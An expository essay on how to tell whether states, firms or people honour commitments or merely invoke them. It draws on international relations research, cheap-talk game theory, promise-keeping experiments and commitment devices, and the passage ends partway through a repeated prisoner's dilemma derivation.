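# Telling kept commitments from rhetorical ones: what a record of compliance shows

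## What separates honouring a commitment from invoking it

A commitment is a promise or rule that binds the later conduct of a state, firm or person. Governments cite the treaties they have signed, and companies cite their codes of conduct. Citing a commitment is easy, yet other people rely on it when making decisions, such as whether to disarm or whether to regulate an industry by law. Political scientists, lawyers and economists therefore share the old problem of telling, from what a party has done, whether it keeps a commitment or only talks about it.

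The problem turns up even in simple cases. Suppose a firm has promised not to sell any product until an outside laboratory has tested and passed it. Ten years later the firm has never sold an untested product, and it mentions this often.

Very different firms could have produced that record. One wanted to sell early several times but waited because it had promised to. Another never wanted to sell early because its customers buy only certified goods, so it would have sent everything to the laboratory even without the promise. A third wanted to sell early and in effect did, by hiring a laboratory that passes everything it receives. A fourth has not had to delay a sale so far, because the laboratory always finished before the factory did. Nobody, perhaps not even its directors, knows what that firm will do when a rival is about to ship first.

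A firm can also break the promise without acting in bad faith. Suppose it intends to wait for the test results and tells its distributor to hold the stock, but the distributor sells a batch early. This is still a breach, and buyers of the untested goods face the same risk as if it were deliberate. The firm needs a better contract with its distributor, because dishonesty did not cause the breach.

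| Firm | What lies behind its record | Evidence that would separate it from the firm in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its word | Wanted to sell early, waited because of the promise | Launch plans showing that an early sale would have paid, and that the firm held back |
| Never wished to sell early | Would have tested everything anyway | Testing that was just as thorough before the promise, or on products outside it |
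| Meets the letter with a worthless test | Sells when it likes, with a certificate attached | A second laboratory repeats the tests and the products fail |
| Not yet tempted | Waiting has never cost it anything | Whether it controls its own stock, and so could wait if it chose to |
| Willing but unable | Tried to wait and failed | (Against a firm that broke its promise by choice:) instructions to the distributor, money spent on prevention, a prompt recall |

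Almost nothing in the right-hand column appears in the sales record, and outsiders rarely see some of it, especially launch plans. "Not yet tempted" differs from the other rows because it describes the state of the evidence more than the character of the firm. Once tempted, the firm will turn out to belong in another row.

### Compliance, honouring, invoking

*Compliance* is doing what the commitment requires, for whatever reason. *Honouring* is complying because of the commitment, including when the party would otherwise prefer not to. *Invoking* is citing the commitment, whether or not it affects conduct. All the firms in the table can invoke the testing promise, and the first four comply with its wording, but only the firm that keeps its word has clearly honoured it.

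Commitments come in several overlapping kinds. A *standing commitment* applies to every future occasion of a stated kind until the party withdraws it. A *voluntary pledge* is a public commitment that no law required the party to make, and the testing promise is both a voluntary pledge and a standing commitment. An *adjudicated commitment* is an obligation whose content a court, tribunal or arbitrator has fixed for a particular party, such as an order that a firm recall a specific batch by the first of March.

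Nobody can judge compliance with a rule until they know what it requires. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, an essay on international law, contrasts two obligations. At the end of 2012, one could check whether a state had made the binding emissions cuts it accepted under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But one can't judge whether a state has given a foreign investor "fair and equitable treatment" until someone spells out which actions the phrase rules out. The firm with the worthless test had made a similarly vague commitment, because "an outside test" did not have to be one the product could fail.

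Even when a rule is definite, states may comply with it by degrees. *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, another work on international law, points to studies of environmental and human rights norms where this happens, and where the degree and circumstances of compliance often matter more to the participants than whether a state is judged compliant. Saying that a state honoured a commitment implies that the commitment affected its behaviour, but the paper adds that even a full account of how far states conform would not explain the causal relation between law and behaviour.

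### The counterfactual definition

A party honours a commitment to the extent that it acts differently from how it would have acted, on the same occasions, had it never made the commitment.

A party's compliance rate can differ widely from its honoured share, which is the share of occasions on which it complied because of the commitment. Let C be the share of occasions on which the party complied, and B the share on which it would have done the required thing anyway. If the commitment never made the party behave worse, the honoured share is C − B. In an invented example, two firms have twenty products each. The first waited for the laboratory all twenty times but would have waited eighteen times without a promise, so its honoured share is 100% − 90%, or 10%. The second waited fifteen times but would have waited only three times without the promise, so its honoured share is 75% − 15%, or 60%.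 The promise changed the second firm's behaviour far more, even though that firm broke it five times.

Five of the second firm's products went out untested, so it isn't necessarily the better one to buy from. Compliance protects the customer on the day. The honoured share matters to someone who wants to know what the promise contributes and what might happen if circumstances changed.

Researchers cannot observe B, which is how the firm would have behaved if it had not made the promise. They have to estimate it from evidence such as the firm's earlier conduct or the conduct of similar firms that promised nothing, but firms that sign up are often those that would have behaved well anyway.

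The definition counts only the conduct the promise was meant to govern. The promise led the firm with the worthless test to buy certificates, but it did not change when dangerous goods reached the shops. The firm that nothing has yet tempted scores zero, because it would have waited with or without the promise. Even a thoroughly trustworthy firm scores zero if it has never had a reason not to wait. The definition describes only what a commitment has done so far, and most people want to know more than that about a party.

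### Why sincerity is a different matter

The definition contains nothing about what the party thinks or feels. A firm that waits for the test purely because breaking a public promise would bring bad press has honoured the promise, so long as it would not have faced that press without having promised. (If a safety law would have punished the early sale anyway, the credit goes to the law.)

Sincerity is a state of mind in which the speaker means what it says, and it does not determine whether the speaker honours a commitment. A director may sincerely intend to wait and then give way when the bank calls. Another may promise with no intention of waiting, but wait anyway because customers, staff and insurers have believed the promise and breaking it would be too expensive. Both have made a promise. Hanrieder (2008), in *Moralische Argumente in den Internationalen Beziehungen* (an article on moral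 arguments in international relations), recalls the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that a spoken promise is a promise even when the speaker never plans to keep it. The social convention creates the obligation, whatever the speaker's private reservations.

Still, if observers could tell who was sincere about a commitment, they could make a good guess at who would keep it. A group of German political scientists spent several years studying a very similar problem.

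### An attempt to read motives in negotiations

In the 1990s, scholars debated why states cooperate. Rationalist theories could explain why states would *want* to cooperate, but they also described a world so dangerous that cooperating looked reckless. Critics such as Harald Müller and Thomas Risse thought that language explained how states managed to cooperate anyway. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who argue in earnest open their own aims to discussion and yield only to the better argument. Frank Schimmelfennig developed the rival view, "rhetorical action", in which negotiators choose their arguments for effect, as a lawyer does.

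Between 1999 and 2005, a joint project in Berlin and Frankfurt, led by Müller and Risse, studied the dispute in real negotiations. These included the talks on the treaty banning land mines, the International Criminal Court, child labour and climate change, and the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When negotiators argue, they appeal to an authority that both sides accept, very often a treaty they have already agreed to, so much of what the researchers heard was parties invoking commitments.

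According to Hanrieder, the group wanted to show that sincere argument was at work and to distinguish it from rhetoric and plain bargaining, but gave up that aim. Hanrieder cites the project's own stocktaking, Deitelhoff and Müller's *Theoretical paradise – empirically lost?* (2005). In an earlier report from inside the project, *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (2004), Ulbert, Risse and Müller found that negotiators gave reasons everywhere. Even those who were plainly haggling kept justifying their demands by accepted norms, so a principled argument did not identify a principled speaker. They called the orientations behind the arguments "empirically impossible to ascertain with any certainty".

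Data were short, since written protocols existed for only four of eight cases and much of the talking happened in corridors. But the deeper obstacle to telling strategic negotiators from sincere ones was that the strategic ones had good reason to act sincere. A delegate who kept repeating the same lines still had a veto but rarely moved the talks. To have any influence, delegates had to answer objections and show some openness to being wrong, whatever their original motive. Risse calls this "argumentative entrapment". Ulbert and colleagues report several cases in which more powerful parties shifted towards the arguments of weaker ones, and they could report this without knowing whether anyone was sincere.

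The project's many interviews do not solve this problem, because a strategic delegate has the same reasons to sound sincere to a researcher afterwards as to an opponent during negotiations.

So the group stopped asking which motive lay behind an argument and asked instead under what conditions arguments change anything. It looked for public signs of an effect, such as an outcome against the will of the stronger parties, or an explicit concession followed by a change of position that no outside event explains. According to the report, the main point of testing rival explanations is to establish how the talks would have gone without the arguing. The definition of honouring has the same counterfactual form. The case studies did not follow the agreements into implementation, so they do not show which promises the states later kept. But there is little reason to expect motives to become easier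 to read after the signing, when a party that invokes its commitments has at least as much reason to look sincere as it had during the talks.

### Whether the project gave up too soon

Not everyone accepted the retreat, and Hanrieder notes that the finding is disputed. Nicole Deitelhoff, who had worked on the project, later tried an indirect method in a study of how states negotiated the International Criminal Court. She looked for changes of position that neither the parties' original interests nor the interests of the most powerful states could explain, and inferred "islands of persuasion" from them.

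Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, objects that Deitelhoff did not test the rhetorical explanation. Ruling out power and interest does not establish persuasion, since a state may also give way because holding out has become embarrassing. That seems right, and it also applies to the firm and its laboratory. A costly wait that profit cannot explain might come from conviction or from fear of bad press, and ruling out profit does not show which. Hanrieder goes further and argues that genuine persuasion is "neither observable nor knowable".

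Deitelhoff counters that the pressure to comply must come from at least some people who believe in the norm, because if everyone used norms cynically, and everyone knew it, citing one would embarrass nobody. Hanrieder replies that a rule-breaker faces social sanctions whatever the people around it privately think, because they too respond to each other's public conduct and cannot know each other's private beliefs. The two positions have much the same implications for a party's own record, though. Even if Deitelhoff is right, the believers need not include the party that made the promise. An insincere firm can honour its pledge because its customers take the pledge seriously.

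The question of whether a commitment is sincere or strategic may also have no clear-cut answer. Looking back in 2017, Deitelhoff concluded in *Billiges Gerede und leeres Geschwätz?* (roughly, "Cheap talk and empty chatter?") that the two mostly occur together, with negotiators arguing partly for effect and partly in earnest. The same is probably true of a company whose safety staff believe in the testing promise and whose sales staff regard it as marketing.

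### From motives to dispositions

Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, advise scholars to leave aside "unanswerable questions about actors' motives" and to study what is said, in what contexts and to what audiences. This is good advice for studying rhetoric, but someone who has to rely on a promise needs to know more than what was said, because people who honour a commitment and people who only invoke it can say the same things.

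*Testing sincerity*, a study of Henry Kissinger's talks with the Chinese leadership in February 1973, describes a method for judging sincerity that looks beyond what the speaker says. Analysts who use it accept that a statement may be insincere, so they must show that it fits the speaker's interests and earlier commitments. This check can expose a statement that the speaker had no reason to mean. It helps less with the firm and its laboratory, where the worry is what happens when interest and promise conflict.

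A buyer needs to know what the firm *would do* if waiting cost it a week's sales, or a year's, or if nobody would ever find out. That depends on the firm's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A firm can be disposed to keep its promise before anything has tempted it to break it, just as glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it. The trustworthy firm and the opportunist have different dispositions, even though both score zero on the counterfactual definition because waiting has cost them nothing.

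Dispositions come partly from motives, so someone could object that this account brings motives back in. But if two motives would lead to the same conduct in every situation that might arise, a person relying on the promise loses nothing by failing to tell them apart, though a moral judge might still care about the difference. If the motives would lead to different conduct in some situation, people can look for that situation and observe what the party does. Occasions when keeping the promise disadvantages the party are therefore especially valuable as evidence.

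Dispositions also come in degrees, which the question "does it keep its word?" tends to hide. A firm may reliably wait when the delay costs a month's profit and reliably not wait when the delay threatens bankruptcy, which is neither contradictory nor very unusual. The firm with the unruly distributor may be strongly disposed to try, but its customers still need to know whether it can hold back the stock.

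## When statements that cost nothing carry information

Until keeping a commitment becomes expensive for the firm, a buyer has little to judge it by except what it says. Most of what it says is *cheap talk*, which is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and makes claims the receiver cannot verify. Such talk can still carry information, even though a liar can produce it as easily as anyone else.

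Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that a message that costs nothing to send can't be informative. The listener acts on the message, and the speaker usually cares how. In their example, a company has to place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If able people find the easy job dull and less able people find the demanding one miserable, Sally will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor performance, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

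Most real speakers fall somewhere between these two Sallys. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information gets through when the speaker and listener want similar but not identical things.

### How much a biased speaker can convey

A hypothetical firm knows how safe its product is, measured by a number t from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (perfectly safe). The regulator knows only that every value of t is equally likely. The firm sends a message, and the regulator then chooses y, how freely the firm may sell, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants y to equal t, so its loss is (y − t)². The firm wants a little more freedom than the product deserves, so its loss is (y − t − b)², where b is the size of its bias. Both sides know b.

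The firm would not report its exact number honestly. If the regulator believed every reported number, the firm would add b to the true one. If the regulator subtracted something to correct for this, the firm would add that amount too.

Vaguer messages can work, though. Suppose the firm only reports which of several intervals t falls in, and the intervals have boundaries a(0) = 0, a(1), a(2) and so on up to 1. The boundaries then follow from the payoffs:

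1. A regulator that hears "t lies between a(i−1) and a(i)" does best by choosing the midpoint, because every value in that interval is still equally likely.
2. A firm whose product sits exactly on the boundary a(i) must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it. Otherwise firms just next to the boundary would want to send the wrong message.
3. With squared losses, that firm is indifferent when its ideal decision, a(i) + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. So a(i) + b = [a(i−1) + 2a(i) + a(i+1)] / 4.
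4. Rearranging gives a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b.

In other words, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so x is about 0.133 and the cuts fall near 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2. The firm can therefore send at most three meaningful messages, "poor", "fair" and "good", and the regulator responds with decisions of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733 respectively.

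A firm with a product at 0.4 wants a decision of 0.45. Saying "fair" gets it 0.3, which is too strict by 0.15. Saying "good" gets it 0.733, which is too lenient by 0.283. (In this model the firm dislikes too much freedom, perhaps because accidents would ruin it.) The firm would exaggerate a little if it could, but the only exaggeration available is too large, so it truthfully says "fair".

In general, N messages require 2N(N−1)b to be less than 1, so two messages require b to be below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, the regulator learns nothing. The maker of the worst possible product, at t = 0, then wants a decision of at least 0.25. Admitting the danger would lead to a decision of 0, while revealing nothing would lead to 0.5, which is at least as close to what it wants. If even that firm gains nothing by admitting the danger, no other firm will either.

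| Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of the regulator's expected loss that talk removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0% |

The percentages follow from the same formula and compare the regulator's expected loss with its loss if it had heard nothing. Three crude words reduce the loss by a surprising amount when the bias is small.

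The intervals also get longer towards the end of the scale that flatters the speaker. When b = 0.05, "poor" covers 13% of the scale and "good" covers 53%. Admissions in company statements should therefore be fairly precise and self-praise vague, even from firms that never lie. A firm that announces a safety score of 0.62 has conveyed no more than "good", because rivals at 0.5 and 0.9 would have wanted to tell the regulator something equally impressive.

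The firm is also worse off because of this. With b = 0.05, its expected loss is about 0.018, but the loss would be only 0.0025 if it could guarantee exact honesty. It would therefore pay something for a way to commit itself to honesty.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria of this interval form exist under much more general preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, later found incorrect statements in the proof, although the theorem is correct. A more serious qualification is that the game always has another equilibrium, the "babbling" one, in which the regulator ignores every message and the firm, knowing this, says whatever it likes. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but Farrell and Rabin think it absurd where the speaker has no reason to lie, because people who share a language start from the usual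 meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right, but the informative equilibrium then depends on a habit of listening, which a long run of empty statements could presumably weaken.

### Promises about one's own conduct

A product's safety is already a fact when the firm talks about it. A pledge is about something the firm has not yet done, and making the pledge may change what the firm wants to do.

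Farrell and Rabin give two conditions for believing a statement of intention. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. For example, Susan wants to dine with a friend and tells him she is going to a certain restaurant. Her statement meets both conditions, because she wouldn't send him there if she were going elsewhere, and once she expects him there, she wants to go herself.

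The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme. Each of two partners does better by slacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both worked hard. In this situation, "I will work hard" fails both tests, because a partner who plans to slack would also like the other to believe it, and being believed gives neither partner a reason to work.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a harder case in 1990. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

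| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says she will hunt stag. The statement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and only 8 by chasing rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis has already decided to chase rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which gets Artemis 8 instead of 7. She would therefore say the same thing whatever she planned to do, so Aumann held that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Charness (2000) quotes him in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Calliope also needs a lot of persuading, since hunting stag is better for her only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that Artemis will do the same.

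Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's worry seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. There is a decent argument for their view. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she should hunt stag, because 9 beats 8. She would therefore be insincere only if she doubted that her words would work and said them anyway because they can't hurt. If the hunters talk before they have made up their minds, and each thinks the other is listening, that doubt may not arise. If Artemis has already chosen before they talk, Aumann's worry looks much stronger.

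The promise never to sell an untested product isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to sell early wants its customers' trust at least as much as one that plans to wait. The promise is self-committing if customers would notice an early sale and leave, since their belief in it then gives the firm a reason to keep it. The firm has no such reason if customers would never find out.

A reader also has to work out the firms' payoffs before deciding how much weight to give "we will wait if our rival waits". The statement may carry information in a stag hunt, where each firm would rather both waited than go first alone. It carries no information in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather go first whatever the other does.

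### Why everyone sounds law-abiding

States constantly appeal to treaties and moral principles. Goldsmith and Posner (2002), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, argue that these appeals could persist even if no state cared about law or morality. They are replying to scholars who take the appeals as evidence that states cannot be purely self-interested. Those scholars reason that nobody would believe such appeals from purely self-interested states, so leaders would stop making them.

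1. States differ as partners. Some have stable political systems and compatible interests, while others are unstable or hostile.
2. Outsiders can't easily tell which is which, and they treat a state worse if they suspect it of being unstable or hostile.
3. Legal and moral talk is cheap, so a reliable state has every reason to use it to deflect suspicion.
4. Once reliable states talk this way, silence becomes suspicious. A state that declared treaties meaningless would mark itself as a bad partner.
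5. Unreliable states therefore talk the same way.
6. So everybody invokes the law, whether or not the law moves anybody.

If this is right, a state that cites its commitments tells its listeners very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 states are reliable and all of them cite their treaties, as do 36 of the 40 unreliable ones. Citing treaties then adds little to a state's credibility, because an observer should raise the probability that it is reliable only from 60% to 62.5% (60 out of 96). Refusing to cite them does far more damage, because all four silent states are unreliable.

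Step 4 is the weakest. If listeners ignored legal talk altogether, as in the babbling equilibrium, silence would carry no stigma and nobody would need to speak. Some convention must already have made silence look bad, and self-interest alone doesn't explain why that convention uses the language of law. Goldsmith and Posner partly explain this by arguing that talk also helps states coordinate, and that the vocabulary of obligation works for this even when states have no morals. Two navies that both want to avoid collisions can settle on a line by calling it the legal boundary. Such a statement can pass both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, so here listeners do learn from legal talk what a state will do, though not because the state respects the law.

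The argument also proves less than its authors claim. They conclude that strategic incentives, not a desire to comply, produce the rhetoric. But the steps above show only that amoral states *could* talk this way. States that honoured their treaties would talk the same way, as would a mixture of the two. The argument does show that "they must care about it" doesn't follow from "they all invoke it".

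Goldsmith and Posner extended these ideas into a wider theory in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), deliberately excluding a preference for complying with law from the interests they ascribed to states. Critics pointed out that a theory that excludes this motive from the start can hardly show that it is absent. Andrew Guzman, in *How International Law Works* (2008), kept the assumption of self-interest but reached a more hopeful conclusion, because a selfish state still has to consider reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. Paul Schiff Berman's *Seeing Beyond the Limits of International Law*, a 2006 review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, objects to treating the state as a single actor with fixed interests. Some judges, officials and campaigners within a state will take up words that the government meant only for show.

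### Words that come to bind an insincere speaker

Berman's point suggests that a statement with no consequences for the speaker at first can acquire them later. Frank Schimmelfennig made the best-known case for this in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of how the European Union came to admit the former communist states of central and eastern Europe. The Berlin and Frankfurt project had set out to test his idea of rhetorical action.

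In his account, self-interest explains the members' opening positions well. Some members, including Germany, stood to gain from enlargement, while others expected to lose subsidies or influence. The candidates were too poor and too dependent on the Union to force it to admit them, so the members first offered association agreements without a promise of membership. Yet in 1993 the members agreed in principle to admit the associated countries, and eight of those countries joined in 2004.

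Schimmelfennig explains the change by the members' earlier statements. For decades western European governments had described their community as the home of all European democracies, and the candidates and their supporters quoted this back at them. A government that opposed enlargement because of its cost would have had to admit publicly that the founding principles applied only when they were cheap, which would have damaged its standing in a community it valued. So the reluctant members stopped opposing enlargement openly, although their preferences had not changed. This is *rhetorical entrapment*, in which a party's own earlier words make it too embarrassing to refuse what those words imply.

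If the account is correct, the reluctant members honoured a commitment that some of them may have made without expecting to have to keep it. But enlargement might have happened anyway. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Anna Vachudova argued in 2003 that it served the existing members' long-term economic and geopolitical interests and cost them rather little, in which case the rhetoric mattered less than it seems. The terms of entry suggest a mixed answer. The old members could delay the free movement of workers for up to seven years and phased in farm payments to the newcomers, so they still bargained hard over what the old speeches hadn't mentioned. Entrapment probably works best on yes-or-no questions that a speaker has already answered in public, and it requires an audience whose good opinion the speaker needs.

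Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer version of the process in a 1999 essay on how governments come to accept human rights norms. A repressive government first denies that the norms apply to it, then makes concessions to quiet its critics, and in doing so accepts the terms of a debate that it later finds hard to leave. The authors listed signs that a norm has gained what they called "prescriptive status", meaning that the government treats it as valid even if it still breaks it:

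- it ratifies the relevant treaties, including the optional parts;
- it writes the norm into its constitution or domestic law;
- it gives citizens some way to complain of violations;
- it stops dismissing criticism as foreign interference, and it speaks of the norm in the same way whatever the audience.

Most of these go beyond talk, because a new law or a complaints office gives other people something to use against the government. Whether ratifying a treaty changes how governments treat people is a separate question. Speaking the same way to everyone, however, is still only talk, so we need a reason to count it as evidence.

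### Saying the same thing to every audience

A speaker who uses a norm only for effect will want to adjust it to each audience. The invented firm might tell customers that it always waits for the laboratory and tell investors that the promise will never delay a launch. At least one of those audiences has heard something false. Inconsistency is therefore strong evidence against a party, and it is easy to collect because someone only has to compare the two statements.

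Consistency is harder to interpret. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several receivers and compares different ways of communicating with them. To see the effect of an additional listener, suppose the firm wants the regulator to rate its product 0.3 safer than it is, and wants a public fund that pays for safety improvements to rate it 0.2 less safe than it is, since a low rating brings more money. The firm cares equally about both ratings.

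If the firm speaks to the regulator and the fund separately in private, the regulator learns nothing, because the firm's bias of 0.3 is above the limit of 1/4. The fund gets at most two meaningful messages. If the firm must make a single public statement, both listeners arrive at the same rating, and the firm's two squared losses together give it the same incentives as a single bias of (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05. As worked out earlier, this bias allows three messages. Both audiences learn more from the public statement than they would in private, because any exaggeration that helps the firm with one of them costs it money with the other.

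If the firm had wanted both ratings 0.3 too high, the average bias would still have been 0.3 and the public statement would have carried no information. So consistency across audiences carries little information unless they want to hear different things. A company that praises safety to regulators, customers and journalists gives little evidence of its commitment, since all three like to hear it. Praising safety in the same terms to impatient investors would be more informative.

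A party that expects its private remarks to leak will keep them consistent with its public ones out of caution, whatever it intends. The best comparisons therefore use statements the speaker didn't expect the other audience to hear, but outsiders rarely have those until a court or a whistleblower reveals them.

### Experiments on bare promises

All of these models assume that people say whatever benefits them most. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and experimenters have tested this with money at stake.

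In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara play a trust game in pairs. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and let player B decide. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose to "roll", which gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. Nobody told A what B had chosen, so an A who ended up with nothing could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or the roll had failed. A selfish B would take the $14, so an A who expected B to be selfish would stay out.

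In some sessions, B could first send A a written note saying anything B liked. The notes were not binding, but 28 of 42 Bs (67%) chose to roll when they could send one, compared with 20 of 45 (44%) when they could not. The share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. When A and B each received $7 if A stayed out, which made trust less attractive, notes raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B had no such effect.

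Across the two versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll chose to do so, compared with 33% of the Bs who could have promised but didn't. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of promising, because the Bs decided for themselves whether to promise, and those who already meant to roll could easily do so. In the $7 version, only 16% of the Bs who could have promised but didn't chose to roll, compared with 25% of the Bs who had no chance to write. That suggests that Bs who already meant to roll were more likely to promise, although the numbers are small. Comparing sessions with and without notes avoids this problem.

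The students might have responded to words because they worried about what the experimenters thought of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove that worry, and its data were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Charness and Dufwenberg favoured an explanation they call guilt aversion, in which people dislike giving others less than those others expect. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at τ, then B thinks A expects about 10τ dollars, and B feels guilt in proportion to that sum when taking the $14. B rolls when 14 − γ·10τ is less than 10, where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. On this account, a promise raises A's expectations, and B, knowing this, would feel guiltier about taking the $14. As predicted, Bs who rolled thought that A expected more of them.

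A promise normally raises hopes as well, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. People might simply dislike breaking their word and also assume that others can guess what they will do, which would produce the same pattern of beliefs.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two. In Jena, 192 students took part in six sessions of eight rounds each. In every round, two students exchanged short written messages without knowing which of them would later make the decision. One was then picked at random as the "dictator", who could either keep €14 and leave the other nothing, or "roll", taking €10 and giving the other a five-in-six chance of €12. In 79% of cases, a student's messages contained a promise to roll.

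Before the dictators decided, Vanberg switched the partners in half the pairs. The dictators knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had heard in the earlier conversation. The recipients knew only that a switch was possible. A recipient who had received a promise was therefore equally hopeful whether or not the current dictator had made it, and the dictator knew that.

| Dictators who had promised to roll | Their estimate of the recipient's confidence in a roll (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
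|---|---|---|
| Still facing the person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% (227 of 309) |
| Facing someone who had a promise from another student | 0.76 | 54% (129 of 238) |
| Facing someone who had no promise from anyone | 0.62 | 52% (29 of 56) |

Perceived expectations hardly differ between the top two rows, but rolling falls by 19 percentage points. In the bottom two rows, rolling stays about the same even though expectations clearly differ. The switch therefore isolates the effect of having given one's own word to this particular person, with that person's expectations held nearly constant. Vanberg concludes that people have some preference for keeping promises as such.

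The switch also separated people who had just been chatting, but conversation alone doesn't seem to have made dictators kinder. A rough check is to look at the dictators who made no promise, who rolled 52% of the time with their original partner and 54% with a new one who had received a promise from somebody else. Vanberg did not rule out that expectations matter. Dictators who thought the recipient was counting on them were more likely to roll, even after allowing for promises and switching, though that may reflect other differences between people.

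The experiment also estimates what the same sort of people would have done without the promise, which a record of compliance usually doesn't show. Promisers who stayed with the same partner complied 73% of the time, and about 54% would have rolled anyway, so the honoured share under the counterfactual definition is roughly 19%. Promises changed some conduct even between anonymous strangers, with no penalty for breaking them. But most of the promise-keeping would have happened regardless, more than a quarter of promisers broke their word, and they stood to gain only €4 by doing so.

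Findings about promises between students may not apply to a company's promises to the public, and the switched dictators suggest one reason why. They knew that their partner was relying on a promise, but somebody else had made it, and it had no detectable effect on what they did. A new chief executive or an incoming government is in a similar position with a predecessor's promises, so whatever makes individuals keep their own word may not pass to the next person in the job. The analogy is limited, since successors also inherit lawyers, staff and customers who remember what the organisation said.

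## Devices that make a promise costly to break

A new chief executive who feels no duty to keep a predecessor's promise may still keep it if the consequences of breaking it would be bad enough. A *commitment device* is an arrangement a party makes in advance that removes later options or makes breaking a promise more damaging to itself. Even a party that means to keep its word can want one, because it may later have good reason to break the promise even if its aims never change.

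### Why the best plan is not the best act later

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But if people build there, the government's best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The numbers below are invented. The houses are worth 10 to their owners, floods would do 50 of damage to unprotected houses, and levees cost 30.

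| Outcome | Total value to society |
|---|---|
| No houses | 0 |
| Houses with levees | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Houses without levees | 10 − 50 = −40 |

The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build levees, because nobody who believed this would live on the flood plain. But once houses exist there, society's payoff is −20 if the government builds levees and −40 if it doesn't, so it builds them. People expect this, so they ignore the announcement and build their houses, and taxpayers pay for the levees. Society ends up at −20, when it could have had 0 if nobody had built there.

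This is *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, and other people foresee this. Kydland and Prescott stress that it happens even when the government considers the whole future each time it decides. By the time it decides about levees, people have already built, and nothing makes it consider how their expectations of that decision led them to build. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public does best if everyone may copy it, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent.

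A law against building on the flood plain would solve the first problem by removing the later choice. The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in the 1950s that giving up options can strengthen a party, and he used bargaining as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that a house is worth £200,000 to a buyer and that the seller would accept £150,000. The buyer makes an enforceable £60,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than £160,000 for the house. A price of £170,000 would now cost him £230,000, so the seller can take £160,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making some of his own choices worse. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the third party won't cancel it.

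### When keeping a promise pays

A party that cares only about its own payoff keeps a promise when

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × (penalty + value of the future cooperation lost).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm that promised to wait for laboratory tests could make £2 million by selling early. If customers found out, it would pay £3 million in compensation and lose £4 million of later business. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected cost is £1.75 million, so the firm sells early. If better inspection raises that chance to 30%, the expected cost rises to £2.1 million and the firm waits, so better inspection can have the same effect as a larger fine.

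The prospect of future cooperation can be enough to make people keep a promise, even without a fine, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Two partners promise to work hard in every round. Each gets 3 in a round if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both keep the promise until someone breaks it, and after that neither keeps it again. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round.

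1. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).
2. Breaking it now is worth 5 + d + d² + …, which equals 5 + d/(1 − d).
3. Keeping it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which means d must be at least 0.5.

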